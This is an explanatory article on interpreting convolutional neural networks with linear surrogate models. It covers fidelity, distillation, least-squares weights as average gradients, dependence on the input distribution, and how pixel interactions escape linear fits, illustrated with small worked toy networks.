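# Explaining a convolutional neural network with a simple linear model trained to imitate it

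## What does it mean to explain a network with a simpler model?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model, most often used for images, that turns a picture's pixel values into a score for each of several classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". The numbers that govern this calculation come from training on labelled examples, and they are hard to interpret. One way to understand them is to train a much simpler model to reproduce the CNN's outputs, and then interpret that model instead. Researchers call the simpler model a surrogate, and *Learning from learning machines* (2021), a paper on AI in scientific research, describes it as "a model of a model". In the simplest case the surrogate is linear, meaning it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

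### What a CNN computes

Take an image four pixels wide and four high, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, with a bright stripe down the third column:

```
0 0 1 0
0 0 1 0
0 0 1 0
0 0 1 0
```

A filter is a small grid of weights. Suppose this network has a 2×2 filter with −1 in both left-hand cells and +1 in both right-hand cells. The network places the filter on the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds the four products. It then slides the filter one pixel at a time, repeating the calculation until it has a 3×3 grid of sums. The sum is 2 wherever two dark pixels are to the left of two bright ones, so the filter detects the left edge of the stripe. A second filter with the signs swapped detects the right edge.

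Next the network adds a constant, the bias (here −1), to every sum and replaces negative results with zero. This replacement is the network's nonlinearity, a common one called ReLU. Pooling then keeps only the largest number in each neighbourhood. Here the neighbourhood is the whole 3×3 grid, so each filter leaves a single number, which is 1 if its edge occurs anywhere in the image and 0 otherwise. Finally the network combines these numbers into a class score, or logit. In this example, the logit for "stripe" is 2 × (left edge) + 2 × (right edge) − 3, and any logit above zero counts as a stripe. The image above scores 1. If the fourth column were bright as well, there would be no right edge and the score would drop to −1.

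Real CNNs stack many such layers and usually finish with a softmax step, which turns the logits into probabilities. *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide for newcomers by Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), gives the formula for one layer as maxpool(ReLU(A ∗ K + b)), where A is the output of the previous layer, K is the filter, b is the bias, and ∗ is the sliding multiplication. Training determines the values of K and b.

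If a network has only two filters, a person can read them directly. But a ResNet, a widely used type of CNN, has around 50 million parameters, according to *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020). The number of parameters is also only part of the difficulty. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), a doctoral thesis about the smaller, non-convolutional networks of its day, points out that a single weight is usually easy to understand. The network as a whole is harder to understand because the effect of one input can depend on the values of others, and because the intermediate units may not stand for anything a person could name. A meaningful feature may be spread over many units, and each unit may contribute to many features.

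The toy network already has the first of these problems. The effect of brightening the pixel in row 2 of the third column depends on its neighbours. In an all-dark image, the score stays at −3. If only the pixel just below is already bright, the change completes both edges and raises the score by 4, from −3 to 1. If the two pixels below are already bright, both edges already exist and the change does nothing. This kind of dependence is called an interaction, and no sum of separate effects can reproduce it.

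### Why a linear model can be read

A linear model has the form g(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Raising x₁ by one changes the output by w₁, whatever the other inputs are. Each weight fully describes its input's effect, with its sign giving the direction and its size giving the amount.

Even a simple model can be hard to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can make sense of a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. The features also have to mean something to the user. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez (2024) claims that very simple surrogates give understanding, but limits this claim to cases where the features represent recognisable elements of the user's environment. A pixel at a fixed position probably doesn't meet this condition.

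We can fit a linear model to the toy network's scores on six images that differ only in three pixels of the third column. Minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the model's scores and the network's gives −3.67 + 1.33 × (row 2) + 2 × (row 3) + 2 × (row 4).

| Bright pixels in the third column | Network's score | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | −3.67 |
| row 2 | −3 | −2.33 |
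| row 3 | −3 | −1.67 |
| rows 2 and 3 | 1 | −0.33 |
| rows 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| rows 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1.67 |

The weight of 1.33 on row 2 is the average of 0, 4 and 0. It is a fair summary of the six images, but it does not equal the pixel's actual effect in any of them.

### Fidelity and accuracy

This linear model is a surrogate because it was trained to predict the network's score for an image rather than the image's true label. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, so a surrogate is made by distilling a network into a model that a person can read.

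Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. It can be measured in more than one way. The linear model above explains 78% of the variance in the network's scores (R² = 0.78), and it gives the same classification as the network, stripe or no stripe, on five out of six images. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works from 1995 to 2024 that evaluate surrogates by comparing outputs in this way.

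Accuracy is how closely a model's answers match the true ones, so a surrogate can be accurate without copying the network well, or copy it well without being accurate. Suppose a person decides that only the last image in the table, with three bright pixels, counts as a "stripe". The network is then right on four of the six images and its surrogate on five. The surrogate is the better classifier because it fails to copy one of the network's mistakes, but that failure also makes it a worse explanation of the network.

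In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* distinguished a simpler model's accuracy from its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the network, and reported both. On a heart-disease data set, their network, which had at most one layer of hidden units and was not a CNN, classified 84.5% of test cases correctly. The decision tree they extracted from it classified 81.8% correctly and agreed with the network on 94.1%. High agreement keeps the two accuracies close, since they can differ only through cases where the models disagree, here 5.9%. But the network was wrong on 15.5% of cases, so the tree also reproduced many of its errors. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) makes the general point that fidelity measures alignment with a learned model and not with the signal in the data. Some papers, including *Understanding surrogate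 explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the network.

### Global and local surrogates

Fidelity is always relative to a set of inputs, and the choice of set changes what the surrogate looks like. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a function on a region as a low-complexity model that closely approximates the function on that region. The region for a global surrogate includes all inputs of interest, while the region for a local one includes only the neighbourhood of a single input.

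A simple model can imitate a network more easily over a smaller region of inputs. In the toy network, a surrogate for the image with only row 3 bright can give the row 2 pixel its full weight of 4, and a surrogate for the image with rows 3 and 4 bright can give it 0. Each surrogate is correct for its own region but doesn't help explain the other image. Poyiadzi and colleagues showed the same effect with a small neural network (again not a CNN) that separates two crescent-shaped clouds of points. They fitted linear classifiers to its outputs inside circles of different sizes around one point. In the largest circle, the first feature had a positive weight. In smaller circles, the match improved and the weight turned negative. Whether that feature counts for or against the class at that point therefore depends on the size of the circle.

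The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), by Ribeiro and colleagues. It makes many copies of an image with random patches greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model uses only a handful of patches, and their weights serve as the explanation of the network's prediction for that image.

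### Where the method came from

Attempts to turn networks into readable rules go back at least to 1988, when Saito and Nakano searched for if-then rules that matched a network's behaviour. Craven reviews their method and several successors, many of which required the network to have a particular structure or to be trained in a particular way. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, had no such requirements. It used the network only as an oracle, which returns a class for any input, and grew a decision tree from the results. Because the oracle could classify any number of new inputs, TREPAN could query it wherever the tree needed more data. Craven and Shavlik argued that a readable tree could help users trust a system and reveal unnoticed relationships in the data.

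Later work used nearly the same procedure for a different purpose. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, which are groups of models that pool their predictions, into smaller and faster models for settings such as hearing aids, where computing power is scarce. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called their version distillation. They also wanted models that needed less computation to deploy.

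Experiments by Hinton and colleagues show that a network's output probabilities carry much more information than the label alone. A network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot, and such ratios reflect how the network generalises. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller one was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for this training. The small network still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, after they raised a single constant that was set too low. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. These networks were not CNNs but fully connected networks, in which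 every unit takes input from the whole layer before it. The small network was also no easier to interpret, since it had two hidden layers of 800 units each. The same training method can be used for surrogate models, but its success at compressing a network is not evidence that it can explain one.

### Three claims a surrogate may support

People use surrogates to support three kinds of claim, each needing more evidence than the one before. The weakest is that the surrogate predicts the network's output. A stronger claim is that it shows which input features the network depends on. The strongest is that it shows how the network computes its output.

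For prediction, the evidence is fidelity on inputs that were not used in the fitting and that come from the population of interest. A perfect score on the fitting set is not enough. For example, the rule "call it a stripe if at least two of the three pixels are bright" agrees with the toy network on all six images in the table. But when rows 2 and 4 are bright and row 3 is dark, the rule outputs "stripe", while the network detects no edge two pixels tall and scores −3. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match a model on data from "faithful" ones, which must equal it on every input in a stated domain. How hard it is to enforce the stricter condition depends heavily on the kinds of model involved.

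A network depends on a feature if changing that feature would change its output, and a surrogate can agree with the network without showing this. If the top-left corner pixel in some collection of images happens to be bright exactly when the network's verdict is "stripe", a surrogate that uses only that pixel will predict every verdict in the collection. Yet the network may ignore the pixel, as the toy network does when the corner is the only bright pixel outside the third column. Switching the pixel on and off while holding everything else fixed shows whether the network's score depends on it. *Learning from learning machines* supports a similar test when it distinguishes surrogates in general from those of scientific value, which need scientific or counterfactual validation.

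A surrogate that passes every such test may still compute its answers in a completely different way from the network. A table listing the toy network's score for each of the 65,536 possible four-by-four black-and-white images would match the network on every input, and anyone could work out from it which pixels matter and when. But the table contains no filters, edges or pooling. Ras and colleagues accept that a distilled model gives no deep insight into a network's internal representations, and suggest treating its explanation as a hypothesis about why the network assigned a label. They are more confident that it can reveal the features and correlations behind the network's behaviour, but the corner pixel example suggests that these findings are also hypotheses until someone tests them by changing the input.

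A model trained to match a network's outputs need not describe how the network computes them, and this is by design. Hinton and colleagues proposed treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of parameters, so that it could be transferred to a model of another form. This independence is what makes the approach attractive for compression. But it also means that the training target doesn't show how the original network works, so evidence about that has to come from inside the network.

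## How is a linear model fitted to a CNN's outputs?

*Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022) describes three basic steps for fitting a global surrogate: run the black-box model on a data set, train a simple model to predict the black box's outputs, and compare the two models' outputs, typically with R². The choices made before the fit need the most thought, because each one changes what the linear model's weights mean.

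### Which output to imitate

A classifier provides three possible targets for each image: the label it assigns, the probability of a class, and the logit from which softmax calculates that probability.

Labels lose the most information. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) gives the example of two inputs with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Both become the label 1, so a surrogate trained on labels can't tell a marginal case from a clear one. According to *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024), training on labels can also make the second model's probabilities systematically wrong, even if the labels come from an ideal first model, though the second model may still classify well. Sometimes labels are the only output available, for instance from a commercial service that returns nothing else.

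Probabilities preserve the degree of confidence but squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1. With two classes, raising the logit from 5 to 10 only moves the probability from 0.993 to 0.99995, so the surrogate's target barely changes. A linear model also has no upper or lower limit, so it may output 1.2, which *LIMEtree* (2020) warns could confuse a reader who expects a probability. Passing the surrogate's output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, keeps it between 0 and 1. However, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the output is then no longer linear in the inputs, and the weights are harder to interpret.

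Logits are a more natural target than probabilities because they are unbounded, like the output of a linear model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) converts a language model's probabilities back to logits for this reason before fitting a linear surrogate. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones on images and speech, and found that matching logits worked better than matching probabilities. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) also used logits as the target when imitating deep image classifiers. The drawback is that each weight in the linear model then describes a change in the logit, while people usually care about the probability.

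In a network with several classes, logits of −10, 0 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 10, 20 and 30, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. "Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?" (2013) treats this as information that probabilities lose, and a small network learning to copy a large one may well benefit from it. But it can make an explanation misleading, because a linear model trained to imitate the "cat" logit could put large weights on pixels that raise every logit equally and never change the classification. Training the model to imitate the difference between two logits, such as "cat" minus "dog", avoids this.

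### Images, features, loss and penalty

The next choice is which images to run through the network. They can be real photographs, altered copies of real photographs, or random noise, since a CNN returns logits for any grid of numbers of the right size. Burger distinguishes the inputs used to fit the surrogate from the inputs on which it is meant to match the network. The two sets can come from different distributions, but then a surrogate that matches the network well on one set may not do so on the other.

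The linear model gives each feature a weight. The simplest features are pixel values. A 28×28 greyscale image has 784 of them, and a 224×224 colour image, with three values per pixel, has 150,528. LIME instead uses one on/off feature for each patch of the image, and other surrogates use concepts as features.

The usual loss is the mean squared error, (1/T) Σ (g(xₜ) − zₜ)², where T is the number of images, zₜ is the network's logit for image t, and g(xₜ) is the surrogate's output. An error of 2 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 1, so the images with the largest errors have the most influence on the fit.

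Many fits add a penalty to this loss. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) writes the general objective as a measure of disagreement plus a measure of the surrogate's complexity. Two penalties are common for linear models. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and this keeps the weights small. The lasso adds λ times the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses the lasso with λ = 0.01 because a language model often relies on only a few of the sources it is given, and the fit can then succeed with fewer queries than there are features. A CNN may not rely on only a few pixels, so this argument may not apply to images.

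The held-out inputs for the final test must also exclude any used to choose λ. Burger fitted each local surrogate of a small non-convolutional network to 3,000 inputs and tested it on 4,500 others.

### The least-squares formula

Without a penalty, the best weights have an exact formula. Let x be the list of pixel values, f(x) the logit, and g(x) = b + w·x the surrogate, where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels. The best b and w minimise E[(f(x) − b − w·x)²], where E is the average over the query images.

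At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b must be zero. This gives b = E[f(x)] − w·E[x], which means that the surrogate's average output equals the network's. Putting this value of b back into the loss leaves only deviations from the average. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero then gives

Cov(x) w = Cov(x, f(x)), and so w = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)).

Cov(x, f(x)) is a vector with one number per pixel, which measures how strongly that pixel's brightness rises and falls with the logit. Cov(x) is a square matrix that measures how the pixels vary with one another, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for that shared variation.

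Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and a network outputs only the first pixel's value. The pixels' covariances with the output are 1 and 0.9, which on their own make the second pixel look almost as important as the first. Multiplying by the inverse of Cov(x) corrects this, giving weights of 1 and 0.

The formula applies even when the network is far from linear. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) uses it to define the best linear approximation to an arbitrary function, and shows that the approximation's residual has zero covariance with every input. The surrogate's residual can therefore be large and highly structured yet uncorrelated with every pixel.

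### The weights as an average gradient

A network's gradient at an image, written ∇f(x), is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, giving the effect of a tiny change in that pixel on the logit. When the query images are Gaussian noise, meaning that the pixel values jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, least squares and gradients are closely connected. Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, states that

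Cov(x, f(x)) = Cov(x) E[∇f(x)].

When we substitute this into the least-squares formula, Cov(x) cancels with its inverse, leaving w = E[∇f(x)]. Each weight is the average slope of the network's output with respect to the corresponding pixel.

For one input with mean 0 and variance 1, the proof takes a line of calculus. The bell curve p(x) has the property that p′(x) = −x p(x), so

Cov(x, f(x)) = ∫ x f(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = E[f′(x)].

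The third equality is integration by parts, and the boundary terms disappear because the bell curve falls to zero on both sides.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used this result to connect two methods that researchers had mostly studied separately. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients over noisy copies of an image, while a variant of LIME fits an unweighted linear model to the network's outputs on such copies. With Gaussian noise, both converge to the same weights as the number of copies grows. Increasing the spread of the noise, σ, makes the weights more stable but less specific to the individual image. If no gradient of the network is larger than G, moving the explained image by a distance d changes the weights by at most dG/(2σ).

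Engineers use the same mathematics when they fit linear models to computationally intensive simulations, such as those of oil reservoirs, to learn which way to adjust the controls. Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen (2023), in *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation*, emphasise that such a fit estimates the average gradient and "not the gradient at a point". They show that this average equals the gradient of a blurred version of the function, in which each value is replaced by an average over its surroundings. A linear surrogate fitted using Gaussian noise likewise accurately describes a blurred version of the network, without any detail finer than the noise.

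*Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (2017) gives a version of Stein's lemma that requires a gradient only almost everywhere, so the sharp corners that ReLU creates are allowed. An appendix to *A Regularized Online Newton Method for Stochastic Convex Bandits* (2025) states the equality for absolutely continuous functions, which have no jumps, and only an inequality for increasing functions in general. Logits and probabilities from a ReLU network are continuous, but labels are not, so the weights of a surrogate trained on labels are not average gradients. For example, a label that is 1 when x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. Its average gradient is therefore zero, but a line fitted to it on standard Gaussian inputs has a slope of 0.399.

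### One linear map per image

The only nonlinear steps in a ReLU network select which ReLUs output zero and which number each pooling step keeps. If these selections stay fixed, only multiplication and addition remain, so the network is linear. For almost every image, a small enough change to the pixels leaves every selection the same. The network is therefore exactly linear in a small region around that image, and the gradient being averaged is constant there.

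The toy stripe detector from the previous section shows this. Take the image in which only rows 2 and 3 of the third column are bright. Both filters find their edge at a single position, and with those choices fixed the logit is

4 × (the two bright pixels) − 2 × (their four neighbours to the left and right) − 7,

where each bracket stands for a sum of pixel values. This gives 8 − 0 − 7 = 1, the network's actual score. Dimming the row 2 pixel from 1 to 0.9 lowers both the formula and the network's score to 0.6. If both pixels go dark, however, the formula gives −7 while the network gives −3, because the ReLUs have switched off. Around the all-dark image the network has a different map, with a weight of zero on every pixel and a constant of −3.

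*A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) extracts maps of this kind from full-sized CNNs. The tool runs an image x₀ through the network, records how each nonlinear unit acts on it, and holds those actions fixed for a second, freely chosen input x. The output for x is then F(x₀)x + r(x₀), with weights F(x₀) and constant r(x₀). Feeding in an image of zeros gives the constant, and automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients in training, gives the weights. When x equals x₀, the map reproduces the network's output exactly.

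Navarrete Michelini and colleagues found that most of the score for the correct class came from the constant, and that the weights did not look like a template of the object. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the constant contributed an average of 78.5% of the class score in AlexNet, 81.1% in ResNet-152 and 95.0% in DenseNet-161. The constant comes from the network's biases, but it differs between images because the image determines which units are on and therefore which biases reach the output. An exact linear formula for an image can thus attribute little of the score directly to the pixel values.

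A global linear surrogate replaces all these maps with one. When the query images are Gaussian, its weight for each pixel is the average of that pixel's weights in the separate maps. It also has only one constant, so its fixed weights must approximate the variation in r(x₀) or leave that variation in the residual. Yao and colleagues warn that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes in this way.

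Averaging can remove an effect completely. Eshbaugh trained a small non-convolutional network on the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4. The network learned the curve well (R² = 0.98 against the data), but the best linear imitation of the network had an R² of about −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the slopes on one side cancel those on the other and the best line is flat. A weight near zero can therefore mean either that an input has no effect or that its effects cancel.

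### The input distribution is part of the fit

The linear fit can be worked out in full for a single ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x). Suppose that x follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1, written N(μ, 1). The gradient is 1 when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the average gradient, w, is the probability that x is positive. The intercept, b = E[f(x)] − w·E[x], equals the height of the standard bell curve at μ. This result uses the mean of a ReLU under a Gaussian, which Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* as a step towards linear approximations of whole networks.

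| Inputs | Slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(−2, 1) | 0.023 | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| N(0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.73 |
| N(2, 1) | 0.977 | 0.054 | 0.99 |

Every row uses the same function. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the output follows x almost one for one, while someone who saw only the first might think x hardly matters. Both fits are correct, since each is the best line for its inputs. The line in the last row fits almost perfectly because about 98% of its inputs fall on the straight, rising part of the ReLU.

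Buja and colleagues prove that the best linear weights depend on the input distribution if and only if the function being approximated is nonlinear. Two teams could therefore fit linear models to the same CNN, one with daylight photographs and the other with night-time ones, and report different weights without either having made an error.

The weights also vary between samples from the same distribution, even though a trained network normally gives the same output every time it sees the same image. They vary because the fit depends on which inputs are sampled. For example, querying the ReLU at −1, 0 and 1 gives a slope of 0.5, while querying it at 0, 1 and 2 gives a slope of 1. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a regression weight assumes that the underlying relationship is linear, and Buja and colleagues show that its estimate can be far too small or too large when that assumption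 fails. One remedy they discuss is the bootstrap, which refits the model many times on input–output pairs drawn at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and measures how much each weight moves.

### Neighbouring pixels

Adjacent pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, which makes the inverse of Cov(x) very sensitive to small errors. In the earlier example, the network's output is just the first of two pixels. If the correlation between the pixels is raised to 0.99, their covariances with the output are 1 and 0.99, and the formula still gives weights of 1 and 0. But if the network is made slightly nonlinear and this shifts the second covariance to 0.97 in one sample, the weights become roughly 2 and −1.

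The two sets of weights suggest quite different explanations, but the surrogates' outputs are almost identical. They differ by the difference between the two pixels, which has a variance of only 0.02, so held-out fidelity can't reliably show which explanation is right. Burger observed something similar in practice with a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, trained on census data. Across 250 explained cases, changing how the query inputs were sampled changed the surrogates' weights without a comparable change in how much they disagreed with the forest on held-out inputs.

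A penalty stabilises the weights but can make them misrepresent which pixels the network uses. Ridge regression replaces Cov(x) in the formula with Cov(x) + λI, which adds λ to each pixel's variance. With λ = 0.1, the weights in the example are 0.52 and 0.43 before the shift and 0.61 and 0.33 after it. They change much less than they do without the penalty, but they are split between two pixels when the network mainly uses one. The lasso, with a penalty of 0.1 added to half the mean squared error, gives 0.9 and 0 in both cases. That suits this network, but if a network used two nearly identical pixels, the lasso might still drop one.

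Full-sized images often require a penalty. If a pixel is black in every query image, it has zero variance and Cov(x) has no inverse. Cov(x) also has no inverse when there are fewer query images than pixels, and infinitely many sets of weights then fit the queries equally well. For a 224×224 colour image, Cov(x) would have about 22.7 billion entries, so people shrink the images, use patches as features, or fit the weights by gradient descent, which doesn't require computing Cov(x).

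### Noise images and real images

Gaussian noise gives the weights a clear meaning, but it looks nothing like the images people use CNNs to classify. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed one million images of random noise to a CNN that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. The network labelled most of them as 8. They then tried networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using noise with some photograph-like structure. ResNet-152 never used 564 of the classes. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each put all one million images into a single class, so a surrogate trained on those labels would have nothing to learn. The noise images were only 32×32 pixels, while the networks had been trained at 224×224, which probably made the results worse.

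Noise can also produce impossible inputs. In Burger's experiments with census data, about 73% of Gaussian samples were physically impossible, for example because they contained a negative capital gain. The share was nearly the same whether or not the samples preserved the correlations between features (73.20% with them, 72.86% without). Images have a similar problem because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. If each of 784 pixels is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, an average of about 36 pixels per image will fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

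More realistic noise sometimes helps. Borji and Lin averaged the noise images that their network assigned to each digit to make templates for classifying real digits. Templates made from plain noise were right 25.8% of the time, and those made from noise with faint stroke-like structure were right 35.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, structured noise did slightly worse than plain noise (21.7% against 23.7%).

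The alternative is to fit the surrogate to real images, so that its weights at least reflect the right population. But real images are not Gaussian, so Stein's lemma no longer applies. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they used a related averaging method to find what visual neurons respond to. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* reports that the non-Gaussian correlations in natural scenes invalidate the method for neurons with a nonlinear response.

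A linear surrogate can fit a network perfectly and still give weight to an input the network does not use. Suppose the network is again max(0, x), with x drawn from N(0, 1), and add a second, unused input that always equals |x|. Since max(0, x) = 0.5x + 0.5|x|, the least-squares surrogate gives each input a weight of 0.5 and has an R² of 1. The average gradient, however, is 0.5 for the first input and 0 for the second. If the two inputs were jointly Gaussian, the unused one would have received a weight of zero, however strongly they were correlated. A researcher with access to the network's internals can check for this problem by averaging the gradient over the real images and comparing the result with the fitted weights.

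## What do linear weights on pixels capture, and what do they miss?

Each weight in a linear surrogate is a pixel's average effect across images, so it can hide an effect that changes sign from one image to another. For a network that takes only three pixels as input, we can check every possible input and find exactly what the averaging loses.

### A three-pixel network

Suppose an image is a row of three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. A tiny CNN slides the filter (1, −1) along the row, applies ReLU to both results and keeps the larger one:

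f = max(relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂ − x₃)).

The output is 1 if a 0 comes directly after a 1 anywhere in the row, and 0 otherwise.

Because the pixels are independent, each least-squares weight is simply the average change in the output when that pixel goes from 0 to 1. Brightening x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is 0 and does nothing if x₂ is 1, so its weight is 1/2. Brightening x₃ lowers the output by 1 if x₂ is 1 and does nothing otherwise, so its weight is −1/2. Brightening x₂ raises the output by 1 when both neighbours are 0, lowers it by 1 when both are 1, and does nothing when they differ. These changes average to zero, and the best linear model is

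g = 1/2 + (x₁ − x₃)/2.

| Image | Network | Linear model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The network's output has a variance of 0.25 and the residual has a variance of 0.125, so R² is 0.5. The linear model is exactly right when the outer pixels differ, and it outputs an uninformative 0.5 when they match.

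Flipping any one of the three pixels changes the network's output on four of the eight images, so by this measure the pixels matter equally. But someone reading the weights might conclude that the network ignores the middle pixel.

### The linear part and the interactions

To separate what the linear model captures from what it misses, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the pixel values minus their average of 1/2. The network's output is then exactly

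f = 1/2 + (z₁ − z₃)/2 − z₁z₂ − z₂z₃.

The linear part is (z₁ − z₃)/2, and the two products are interactions. Each product equals 1/4 when the two neighbouring pixels match and −1/4 when they differ, so subtracting it raises the output where neighbours differ. A product such as z₁z₂ has zero covariance with every individual pixel, so it contributes nothing to the least-squares weights. The linear part and the interactions each account for half of the output's variance.

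Any function of independent inputs can be split in the same way, as long as its variance is finite. The split consists of a constant, plus a term for each input, each pair of inputs, each triple, and so on. A term's order is the number of inputs in it. Terms for different sets of inputs are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. When pixels can only be on or off, the R² of the best linear model equals the share of variance in the order-one terms. When pixels have grey levels, a single pixel's effect can also be curved, for instance if a network responds most strongly to mid-grey, and a linear model misses this curvature too.

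When pixels are correlated, the split is less clean, and a linear model can capture part of an interaction. In the three-pixel network, if both outer pixels were dark in every image, the output would equal x₂, and a linear model with a weight of 1 on the middle pixel would match it exactly. If both outer pixels were always bright, the right weight would be −1.

The split also depends on the reference point. If we don't subtract the averages, the same function on the same eight images is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ − x₂x₃, and the middle pixel has a weight of 1. This version measures effects relative to an all-dark image, where brightening the middle pixel raises the output by 1. Anyone reporting how much interaction a network has therefore needs to specify the reference point.

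### Patterns that can appear anywhere

A linear model can reproduce the three-pixel network exactly if its input is the sum of the two filter responses, r = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₃), instead of the pixels. The filter responds at the first position only if x₂ is 0 and at the second only if x₂ is 1, so at most one response is nonzero. The sum therefore equals the maximum, and the linear model g = r is exact. The filter and the ReLU have already done the nonlinear part of the calculation. This would fail for a row of four pixels, because 1010 gives a sum of 2 while the network still outputs 1. Named concepts can also serve as nonlinear inputs, and using them doesn't require access to the filters.

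With pixels as inputs, the fit gets worse as the image gets larger. Suppose the image is a row of n pixels, each 0 or 1, and the network counts the places where a 0 comes directly after a 1. Each interior pixel can be the 1 in one pair and the 0 in another, and on average these two effects cancel. The best linear model therefore gives the first pixel a weight of 1/2, the last pixel −1/2 and the rest 0. Its R² is 2/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three pixels, 0.18 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

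Even the two nonzero weights exist only because the row has ends. Suppose the row wraps around, shifting an image never changes the network's output, and shifted images are as common as the originals. Every pixel has the same statistical relationship to the output, so all the least-squares weights must be equal. The surrogate could use only the image's total brightness, even if the network were excellent at detecting cats.

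Real CNNs and collections of photographs satisfy these conditions only roughly. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) describes natural images as approximately translation-invariant, meaning that their statistics are similar at every position. The handwritten digits in the MNIST data set are centred, so a pixel at a fixed position reveals much more about which digit is shown. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), a linear classifier separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with about 87% accuracy, but the best one for separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs from the last five reached only about 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The centring of the digits probably helps explain this difference.

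### A digit network that is mostly quadratic

Belrose and Rigg measured how much of a trained network's behaviour is linear and how much is quadratic, meaning it also includes squares of pixels and products of two pixels. Their network, which was not a CNN, classified MNIST digits using a single hidden layer of ReLU units. They assumed the inputs came from a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions, one per digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images. This let them calculate the best linear model from the network's weights, without running any images through the network.

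The quadratic model was harder to calculate because an image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products of pixel values, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg instead calculated a solution for a simpler input distribution and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

Belrose and Rigg repeated the fits at many points during training. In the first few hundred steps, both the linear and quadratic models left a shrinking share of the variance unexplained, so the network was becoming simpler. This early simplification may depend on the measure, since it disappeared when they compared output probabilities instead. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the linear model's unexplained share began to rise sharply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic model's unexplained share stayed nearly constant over this period, which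 suggests that the network was adding mostly pairwise interactions. At the end of training, the quadratic model still explained over 95% of the variance.

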